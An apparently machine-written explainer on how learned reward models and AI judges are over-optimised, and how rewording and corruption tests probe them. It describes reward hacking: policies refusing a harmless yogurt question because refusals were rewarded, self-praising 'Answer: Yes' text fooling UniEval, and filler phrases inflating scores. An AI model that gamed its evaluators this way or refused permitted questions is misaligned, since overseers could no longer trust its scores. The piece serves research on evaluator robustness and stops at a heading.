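# Testing reward models and AI judges for over-optimisation with rewording and corruption tests

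## Learned evaluators and how policies over-optimise them

A learned evaluator is a model that scores text in place of a human reader. Developers of language models rely on such evaluators because training needs a great many judgements, and human judgement is slow and expensive. A second model, the policy, learns to produce text that the evaluator scores highly. Past some point, however, the policy's scores may keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

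One way to look for the weakness is to change a text and see how its score responds. The score should stay the same in a rewording test, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning, and fall in a corruption test, which damages the content. What these tests can detect depends on what evaluators compute and how a policy comes to exploit them.

### What the evaluators take in and put out

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Engineers usually start with a pretrained language model, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and train it on human comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with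 a preferred response.

To turn pairs into scores, the training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical assumption about choices. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state it compactly. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between two scores:

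P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, or −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, the probability is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

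Adding 10 to both scores does not change the loss, so a score of 1.5 means little by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the example answers the labellers had written averaged 0. The reward model can also lower its loss by using anything that helps predict the labellers' choices. If labellers tend to pick the longer answer, giving longer answers higher scores will lower the loss, just as giving accurate answers higher scores does.

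A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), a step's score is the model's probability that the step contains no error, and the solution's score is the product of the step scores. Three steps scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 give a solution score of 0.51. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.80 for the same solution and does not penalise a solution simply for having more steps. Finer-grained scoring does not make process reward models any safer from over-optimisation by a policy, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies their vulnerability to hacking.

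An AI judge is a general language model that receives written instructions along with the text to assess. It returns a grade or a choice between two responses, sometimes with reasons. One judge in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) grades explanations of charts from 1 to 5 according to whether a reader could check each step, and returns only the integer. Its instructions tell it not to reward fluency, length or confidence. A rewording test is one way to check whether a judge follows such an instruction.

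The types overlap. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a general model to mark every step of a solution +1, 0 or −1, so an AI judge serves as a process reward model. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also distinguishes generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a preference, as many judges do, but are trained for the task.

### Two ways to optimise against an evaluator

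The simpler way is best-of-n. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters stay the same, but the distribution of returned responses shifts towards whatever the evaluator scores highly. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the evaluator scores the answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

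Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, then average over responses from the new policy. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy kept only answers that made up a twentieth of the old policy's total probability, in their old proportions, the divergence would be log 20, about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

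For best-of-n there is a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 64, the formula for best-of-n's divergence gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can always return the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the policy is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws, which is a fair assumption for long answers but not for yes-or-no answers. No such formula exists for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so researchers estimate its divergence from samples.

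### The gold-model experiment

The standard picture of over-optimisation comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality throughout optimisation with human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model of Ouyang and colleagues, and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores throughout. Since the policy never trained on the gold score, that score could serve as an independent measure of quality.

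The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with the starting policy's average gold score set to 0, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve gives a gold score of 1.78 × (1 − 0.445) = 0.99 at n = 64, where d = √3.17 = 1.78. The score peaks at α²/4β = 1 when d = α/2β = 2, where n is about 150. It falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000.

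Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held in a later experiment up to n = 60,000. They trust the reinforcement-learning curve less near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is evidently an imperfect judge of riddles. Results for single prompts are also noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

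Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was gentler. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same number of nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

Later work has found the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The decline can also come early. In a best-of-n test in *APLOT* (2025), the gold scores of several reward models levelled off or fell beyond 2 nats, which is about 19 samples per prompt.

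In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examined how far more preference data delays over-optimisation. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the ceiling by only about 40%. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because log M fitted about as well as its square root for the smallest proxies.

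Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can miss what people want, and that their gold-model design leaves out this source of error, which may matter a great deal. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which training on human preferences raised human evaluators' ratings of performance by 9.4 but lowered measured correctness by 1.8. A gold model that faithfully copied those evaluators would have scored this as an improvement.

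### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats over-optimisation and reward hacking as synonyms, while Gao and colleagues class over-optimisation as a special case of reward hacking. Distinguishing them is useful for testing. Over-optimisation is a stage of optimisation at which the score rises but true quality does not. Reward hacking is a way of raising the score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing better work.

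*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a clear case of reward hacking. Policies trained with heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?", and the reward model rewarded the refusals. A second reward model, not used in training, penalised them.

A policy can exploit its evaluator and still improve overall, at least for a while. For example, it may pad its answers to please the evaluator while also making them more accurate. The score can also rise faster than quality without any identifiable exploit. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to true quality plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise that happens to raise it. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent gain is real, so quality still rises, but more slowly than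 the score. This doesn't explain why quality declined in their experiment, and they look for the explanation mainly in responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Flaws in a reward model can be found before any policy has exploited them. *HARVE* (2026) reports how eight open reward models scored pairs made of a good response and a "hacked" one. They gave the good response the higher score in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but on one attack, hedge stripping, one model did so in only 21%, far below chance. These results measure the flaws, but whether a given policy will exploit them, and whether quality will then fall, also depends on the training.

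### Why accuracy on held-out pairs does not settle the matter

The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out response pairs that it ranks as people did. This is a sensible first filter, because a policy can learn nothing from a reward model whose accuracy is near chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out data were equally robust to optimisation.

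Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between responses from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Held-out pairs from the same source show how well the reward model ranks those responses. But a policy in training soon writes differently, and the reward model must then score a kind of text it has not seen. Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses would not solve this. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will learn the best approximation for those responses, which in general is not the best approximation for later ones.

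Best-of-n has a version of the same problem even though the policy stays fixed. At n = 64, it returns responses from roughly the top 1.6% by the evaluator's score. Only about 3% of pairs drawn at random from the policy contain a response from that region, so an evaluator could rank all of those pairs wrongly and lose only about three points of accuracy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors among the highest-scoring responses, which random pairs rarely include, are the main source of over-optimisation.

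Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. In experiments with *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of held-out comparisons, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality after PPO. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts.

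### Two demands on a score

If the policy will write text unlike the held-out pairs, it makes sense to check what the evaluator's score depends on. Gao and colleagues describe two ways a proxy can fail outside its training data. It may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping, or its score may not depend on something that matters.

A learned evaluator's score should stay the same when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning, and it should fall when the content gets worse, for example because a figure is wrong or a step is missing. Researchers asked much the same of ROUGE and other metrics for text summaries before reward models came into wide use. Current reward models do not reliably meet even the first requirement. *reWordBench* (2025) found that the top models on a standard benchmark were all brittle under small changes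 that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking.

Neither rewording tests nor corruption tests are enough alone. An evaluator that gave every text a 5 would pass any rewording test but be worthless. The reward model that gave high scores for refusing the yogurt question might well pass too, because a reworded refusal is still a refusal. An evaluator that marked down any departure from familiar phrasing could pass corruption tests, because it would lower its score for a wrong figure, but it would also mark down a harmless synonym. A policy trained against it could raise its score by imitating the familiar phrasing without writing anything better.

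## Rewording and corruption tests in summary evaluation, and what carries over

Researchers in automatic summarisation relied on machine scores long before anyone used such scores to train chatbots, because they had too many summaries to grade by hand. Around 2020, several groups began to test the metrics behind these scores by deliberately editing summaries. Most of this work predates 2025, and newer models have since replaced many of those metrics. The test designs don't depend on the metrics, though, and some of them also suit reward models and AI judges.

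### Planted errors

ROUGE, for many years the standard metric for summaries, counts the words or short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs and ROUGE-3 counts triples, while ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. However, two summaries can share most of their words and still differ in whether they are correct, as Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) point out in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*.

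Researchers usually checked a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, did this for 25 metrics on six writing tasks, using 18 criteria such as fluency and relevance. Of the 271 correlations they report, 228 were below 0.3. A low correlation shows that something is wrong with a metric, but not what. Changing only one thing in a text, such as a name, gives a much better idea of what the score responds to.

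Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, built a test of this kind for metrics of factual consistency, which are supposed to measure whether a summary agrees with its source. They set five conditions for such a metric:

- Boundedness: the scores of real summaries lie between the score of an irrelevant summary and the score of a good reference summary.
- Sensitivity: the score tracks how factual the summary is.
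- Robustness: this holds for all the common types of factual error.
- Generality: the other conditions hold in different kinds of text.
- Human correlation: the scores agree with people's judgements of factuality.

To measure sensitivity, they sampled 500 documents with reference summaries from each of three collections: one-sentence summaries of BBC news, longer news summaries, and summaries of written conversations. They put one, two or three factual errors into the summaries and scored them against the source documents. They averaged each metric's scores at each error count and calculated the Pearson correlation between error count and average score. The correlation is −1 if the average score falls in a straight line as errors increase.

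ROUGE-1 rose as the number of errors increased, when it should have fallen. On the BBC summaries, the untouched references averaged 10.61, while summaries with one, two and three errors that did not involve names or other entities averaged 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92. The correlation between the number of errors and the score was +0.98. ROUGE-L was no better at detecting errors. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a sentence reporting that Scotland's renewable energy output had increased. Changing "increased" to "decreased" reverses the meaning but does not change the ROUGE-L score.

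The correlation is a limited measure because it ignores how far the score falls. FEQA, a metric that turns a summary into questions and checks the answers against the source, had a correlation of −1.00 on the BBC data for both entity errors and other errors. But its average score fell from 27.87 to 15.81 with three entity errors and only to 26.06 with three errors of other kinds. An irrelevant summary scored 1.18, so the fall was 45% of the gap between a good summary and an irrelevant one for entity errors, and 7% for other errors. The correlation is also based on only three points, so it must exceed about 0.997 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level.

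Gabriel and colleagues then compared the metrics with human annotations of 500 model-written summaries. The strongest correlation with the annotated errors was −0.17, and FEQA's on the BBC summaries was +0.04. Part of the gap between these results and those of the controlled test arises because the controlled test used averages over hundreds of summaries, which cancel most of the noise, while the human comparison used single summaries. Still, the results suggest that a metric that passes a test with planted errors may not track real ones. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L failed on the planted errors in the BBC summaries and showed no sign of tracking the real ones. FEQA passed on the planted errors but did no better than ROUGE on the real ones.

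### Harmless edits on the same scale

A metric that marks down every change would pass a test made up only of planted errors, so Sai and colleagues also included harmless edits. Most of their 34 templates damage a text in one respect, for example by dropping words or negating a statement. A few "invariant" templates replace a word with a synonym, use a contraction or spell out a number, and these edits should not lower the score.

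They also compared the metric's reaction with a human one. Fifteen annotators rated how much each kind of edit would alter a sentence, from 0 to 10, and Sai and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. With h for the human score and f for the metric's score, the deviation is:

s = (h(changed) − h(original)) − (f(changed) − f(original))

Suppose people think that negating a sentence should lower its score by 0.6, but the metric falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. The deviation is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the metric fell by too little. If people think a synonym should not change the score and the metric falls by 0.2, the deviation is +0.2 and the metric fell by too much. The same measure therefore works for both corruption tests and rewording tests. However, the annotators judged kinds of edit, not the individual sentences that the program produced, so a badly chosen synonym would still count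 as harmless.

A survey, *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), objects that metrics have different scales, and that a metric with a narrow range can only show small deviations. BERTScore, which compares texts through a neural network's representations of their words, is an example. In the GO FIGURE data, it gave the BBC references 83.76 and irrelevant summaries 80.08. Three entity errors lowered the references' score by only 0.55 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but that is 15% of the range the metric uses in practice.

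### Damage that leaves the score high

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, used corruption tests to search broadly for flaws in metrics. They took human-written texts, which they called gold (unrelated to gold reward models), and damaged them enough to make the difference obvious. A metric passes if it ranks the damaged set below the gold set, regardless of the size of the gap. The rule extends to graded damage, so cutting off the last 20% of each text should give a lower score than cutting off the last 10%.

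Metrics passed most of the tests that imitated ordinary mistakes, such as missing prepositions or irrelevant sentences. The worst failures came from tests that He and colleagues designed around how a particular metric works.

| Metric | Damaged or substituted text | Gold score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, overall | A text with no content that calls itself a good summary | 0.864 | 0.905 |
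| UniEval, relevance | The same text | 0.781 | 0.900 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | Ten random tokens at the start | 0.961 | 0.949 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | Ten random tokens at the end | 0.961 | 0.005 |
| GPT-2 perplexity (negated, so higher is better) | Random strings of ten common four-token phrases | −25.64 | −4.46 |

UniEval scores a summary by the probability that a trained language model answers yes to questions such as whether the summary is coherent. He et al. replaced the summary with a text that began "Answer: Yes" and described itself as coherent, consistent and relevant. Although this text had nothing to do with the article, UniEval gave it a higher overall score than the human summaries. A vaguer text, which only called itself a really good summary, scored 0.838, slightly below the human summaries. ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126 on the more specific text, so even a crude metric would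 have detected the substitution.

MAUVE compares a set of machine texts with a set of human texts and represents each text by a language model's features at its last token. With GPT-2, these features mostly reflect the words just before that token, so nonsense at the start of a paragraph barely changed the score. When He and colleagues used RoBERTa instead, the score fell by at least 89% wherever the nonsense was.

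Several metrics, including ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and the standard form of BERTScore, also failed when He and colleagues cut off the end of a summary. BERTScore combines precision (how much of the summary matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference the summary covers). Cutting the end lowered recall but raised precision, and the two changes cancelled out. He and colleagues suspect that different summaries of one article resemble each other most at the start, so cutting the end removes the part that matches least.

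Metrics that score a text by its probability under a language model can also favour text from systems built on the same model. The smallest GPT-2 model scored text from a fine-tuned copy of itself higher (−21.08) than text from the largest version (−24.36), though the largest version should write better. Evaluators built on BART and T5, two other pretrained models, likewise favoured systems built on their own base model.

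The rank rule is easy to apply, but it misses one of the blind spots in the table. MAUVE's score fell by 1.3% when the nonsense stood at the start, so under a strict reading of the rule it passed. He and colleagues sensibly count this as a blind spot anyway, but to do so they also had to judge the size of the drop, which the rule ignores. They also warn against using the tests to rank metrics. BLEU, a word-overlap metric for translation, passed all their translation tests, yet newer metrics agree with human ratings better than BLEU does.

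### Corrections against rewordings

Corruption tests show whether a metric misses damage, but not whether it responds more to facts than to phrasing. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024, revised 2025) compared metrics' responses to factual corrections and to rewording. They used summaries that annotators had marked as inconsistent with the source and had then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or otherwise reword the summaries without changing the facts. A good metric's score should rise after the correction and hardly change after the rewording.

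Of the six evaluators, only GPT-4o-mini, prompted to grade consistency, reliably changed its scores for corrections but not for harmless edits. QuestEval, which works by generating and answering questions, barely reacted to corrections. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore were too sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more when the phrasing changed than when the facts did. UniEval and MiniCheck often gave lower scores to sentences reworded with a negation, even though the meaning was the same. GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source.

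In one edit, Ramprasad and Wallace added a random sentence from the source to an inconsistent summary, and most of the metrics rose at least as much as they did for a real correction. This may not be a mistake. If a summary has two sentences and one is wrong, a metric that averages over sentences gives it 0.5. Adding a true sentence raises the average to 0.67, which is correct if the score is meant to be the share of true sentences. But it would be a bad training signal, because a policy could raise its score by copying sentences from the source without fixing its errors.

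Next, Ramprasad and Wallace tried to raise scores with text that contains no facts. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the 20% of summaries that each metric scored highest, and found the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary entails the information in the document. When this text replaced the summary, it scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. When added to the end of a summary, it raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction did. The gains were often larger than the difference in score between summaries from large models such as GPT-4 and those from much smaller ones. The scores from the prompted GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

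This experiment is closer to what a policy does in training than the other edits are. A policy produces many texts, and whatever the high-scoring ones have in common becomes more frequent, without any list of error types to guide it. Ramprasad and Wallace did a small version of this by hand, using only a table of word pairs.

Mujahid and colleagues have since repeated the harmless edits on summaries of long documents: science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers. None of their six metrics stayed stable under all seven kinds of edit. MiniCheck's scores moved least, but it still had trouble with harmless negations, as did UniEval. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when the legal summaries were paraphrased. Mujahid and colleagues report average absolute changes as well as average changes, because rises and falls in different summaries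 can cancel out and make an erratic metric look stable.

Some of their seven "harmless" edits can legitimately change a score. One shortens the summary further. This adds no false statements, so a score for consistency alone should stay the same, but a score for overall quality might reasonably fall if the edit removes useful content. Another adds a sentence from the source. They score a summary by averaging its sentence scores, so this edit can raise the score of a flawed summary even when the metric makes no mistake. In both studies, a language model wrote the edits. Mujahid and colleagues checked theirs with an automatic inference model but not with human annotators, and Ramprasad and Wallace say only that they believe new errors are rare. Some of the score changes may therefore be correct, because the rewording introduced errors.

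### What happened when researchers optimised the metrics

To learn whether a system in training would find such flaws, someone has to optimise against the metric.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used best-of-n to optimise against ROUGE and against reward models they had trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. People then compared the highest-scoring summaries with reference summaries. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. ROUGE agreed with the labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model without reinforcement learning. On summaries from a policy trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with the labellers 62% of the time.

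Stiennon and colleagues trained policies by PPO against an earlier version of their reward model, gradually loosening the KL penalty. The summaries first improved and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

They also ran some of the earliest edit tests on reward models. The smaller model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the original summary to a version with the participants' roles reversed in 92.9% of cases, and the larger one (6.7 billion) did so in 97.2%. In another test, labellers improved summaries with the smallest edits they could. The larger model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. This suggests a bias towards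 longer summaries, which the role-reversal test was unlikely to reveal because swapping roles barely changes a summary's length.

Stiennon and colleagues report a reward model that passed a corruption test at 97%, and an earlier model from the same family that was over-optimised. Because these were different versions, the results don't quite establish that a single reward model can pass such a test and still be over-optimised.

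BLEURT is a translation metric trained on human ratings, and it scores a translation by comparing it with a reference. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used BLEURT as a training reward, and BLEU scores fell on all three of its main datasets. The drop alone is weak evidence of worse translations, because BLEU measures word overlap with the reference and a better translation may use different words. The researchers therefore read a sample of the translations whose BLEURT score had risen most while BLEU fell. Some had better word order or covered more of the source. Others were about as good as before, although their BLEURT scores had changed a lot, sometimes because of rare words.

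Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, pushed further with minimum risk training. In this method the system produces several candidate translations of a sentence (12 in their case), the metric compares each with the reference, and training lowers the expected loss:

risk = sum over candidates of P(candidate) × loss(candidate)

If two candidates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and losses of 0.4 and 0.1, the risk is 0.31. Moving both probabilities to 0.5 lowers the risk to 0.25. So the system learns to favour candidates that score highly on the metric, much as a policy learns to favour high-reward outputs in reinforcement learning.

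For translation from English to German, BLEURT's score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The system translated unrelated sentences as a German passage about a hotel with a good location and helpful staff. Two versions of the passage, differing in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the passage 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation system's training data, and they suggest that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. Optimising BARTScore, which scores a text by its probability under a language model, produced a system that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

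Training on COMET, another metric based on human ratings, did not cause a collapse. It raised COMET's own score by 13% and that of a similar metric, UniTE, by about 10%, while BLEU fell by 15%. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that COMET and UniTE are more robust. But the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a pretrained base model, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics with the same base tend to move together. BLEURT, which has a different base, rose by less than 2%.

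The hotel passage also shows how little a clean test result can cover. The year before, He and colleagues had included BLEURT in their translation tests, and their catalogue of blind spots lists none for it. They had tested only English text, and in Yan and colleagues' experiments BLEURT caused no collapse when the target language was English. Testing German text might not have revealed the problem either, because a corruption test makes a good translation somewhat worse, and a few such edits would not turn a sentence about politics into a hotel review. Gabriel and colleagues' lower bound, the score of an irrelevant text, is closer to a test that would, but a randomly chosen irrelevant text would probably not have been the hotel passage.

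### What carries over to reward models and judges

Paired edits carry over best from summary evaluation. The original and the changed text answer the same prompt and are alike in most other ways, so any difference in their scores must come from the edit. The paired design suits reward models particularly well because subtracting one score from the other removes the arbitrary offset in their scores. reWordBench already uses it to test reward models with harmless changes.

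Tests that add increasing amounts of damage can also be used on reward models and AI judges, with some care. If a score falls after one error and then stays flat as more are added, it is a poor guide for a policy that already makes several errors per answer, and a test with only one level of damage would not reveal this. Counting errors worked for short summaries because one wrong fact was roughly as bad as another, but in a worked solution, a wrong final answer may matter more than three slips in the explanation. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend test sets whose versions differ in how serious their errors are, which seems better than counting errors.

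Sorting errors by type is also worth keeping, provided that the types come from real output. Gabriel and colleagues annotated errors in model-written summaries, then planted errors of types that covered 96% of those they had found. A tester of reward models can do the same with samples from the policy. But the policy changes during training, so a list of its errors at the start may leave out the ones that matter later.

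The specific blind spots carry over less evenly, depending on what caused them. BERTScore missed cut-off endings because it matches a summary against a reference. A reward model normally sees only a prompt and a response, so it wouldn't miss endings for that reason, though it may for others. UniEval favoured texts that praise themselves because it puts the text and a question about it into the same language model. An AI judge does the same, so the test is worth repeating there.

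The largest difference is that a summary can be checked against its source. If someone changes "increased" to "decreased" in a summary, anyone can confirm the error by reading the article. Some other tasks allow a similar check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with tests. But if a user asks for advice on breaking bad news to a friend, deleting a paragraph removes content and may still improve the answer. There is no source to check, so the tester has to ask people, who may disagree.

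Corruption tests are harder to design when a reward model has to score many kinds of task. Sai and colleagues needed 34 templates for six tasks, each with its own criteria. A reward model for a general assistant has to score stories, code, answers to medical questions and much else, and the same edit can damage one reply and improve another. For example, replacing the answer with a refusal ruins a reply about the health benefits of yogurt but improves one that explained how to make a poison. The tester therefore has to decide which edits count as damage for each kind of prompt, and for refusals that decision depends on the developer's own policy.

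UniEval's scores run from 0 to 1, but a reward model's scores have no fixed limits, and subtracting one score from another does not correct for differences in scale. One reward model may separate good answers from bad ones by half a point and another by five, so a score shift of 0.3 would be large for the first and trivial for the second. The Bradley-Terry model converts a score gap into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response, but this only helps if people actually prefer it about that often.

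The rank rule from He and colleagues avoids the problem of scale in corruption tests because it needs only the direction of the score change. Rewording tests need a unit for measuring the change, because hardly any evaluator gives two different texts exactly the same score and the tester must therefore decide how much change is too much.

### Two fields that rarely cite each other

Much of this literature carries over to reward models, but Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that most reward-model researchers have not studied it closely. He collected up to 300 papers a year from 2021 to 2025 on each of the two subjects, along with a smaller number on AI judges, and sorted the works they cite by words in the title or abstract. Citations from one field to another made up less than 10% of the total. Among reward-model papers, almost 40% of citations went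 to other work on rewards. That share may be too high, because his search words include "policy" and "reinforcement", which also appear in many papers unrelated to reward models. Such overcounting is less likely to explain the low share of citations between fields.

To show the drawbacks of this separation, Gehrmann ran two small experiments. In one, he took a benchmark in which reward models have to pick the better of two translations and tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on its hard examples. For translation from English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, ahead of GPT-4o at 80% and Aya Expanse, an open model with 32 billion parameters, at 79%. For English into German, it scored 68%, about level with Aya Expanse at 69% and ahead of GPT-4o at 61%. It did much worse on translation into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese,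 while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77% respectively. The old metric was therefore the best choice for one of the four language pairs and a reasonable choice for another. The benchmark had not included any translation metric as a baseline, which supports Gehrmann's complaint regardless of the scores.

The other experiment used SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements on summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave language models the human annotators' instructions and asked them to decide whether a source article supported a summary. A metric trained on SEAHORSE data had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while the prompted models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached no more than 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, compared with 73% for human raters, so the two models probably relied on similar features of the text.

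It's not clear how widely the SEAHORSE result applies. The trained metric had learned from the same kind of data as the test, including any annotator quirks, and Gehrmann accepts that these may explain part of the gap. He also cites a study that found the opposite in a similar setting. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiments, a prompted model was the most reliable evaluator, although they measured something different, which was how scores change after edits. Both of Gehrmann's examples also come from tasks with a source text, where metrics are strongest. They are good evidence that a developer who trains a policy to translate or summarise should try the existing metrics, but they provide little evidence about tasks such as giving advice or writing fiction.

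Gehrmann criticises the separation between the fields but doesn't want them to merge. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If developers trained policies on the metrics they used to evaluate them, the evaluation would no longer be independent, and the hotel passage would have looked like progress to anyone who watched only BLEURT. He also fears a monoculture in which everyone optimises for the same few benchmarks. And reward models have to reflect one organisation's rules on matters such as refusals, so they can't serve as a common standard. He proposes that the fields share methods, such as ways of collecting human judgements and checking evaluators, but keep the models themselves separate.

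The same argument applies to the edit tests. Gabriel and colleagues suggested using a metric's results on planted errors as a reward for training better metrics, and Mujahid and colleagues recommended training on harmless rewordings. Either could produce a better evaluator, but the developer would then need to test it on new kinds of edit, because good results on the kinds used in training would be weak evidence about how it handles others.

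## Building a test of rewording

A rewording test has five steps. The tester chooses texts, chooses the kinds of change, generates the reworded versions, checks that they kept the original meaning, and compares the evaluator's scores before and after. A mistake in any of the first four steps will affect the scores and look like a fault in the evaluator.

*reWordBench* is a large test of this kind for reward models. Researchers at Meta and MIT built it by altering the items of RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models. Each of RewardBench's 2,985 items has a prompt, a better response ("chosen") and a worse response ("rejected"), so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

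### Invariance of score and of ranking

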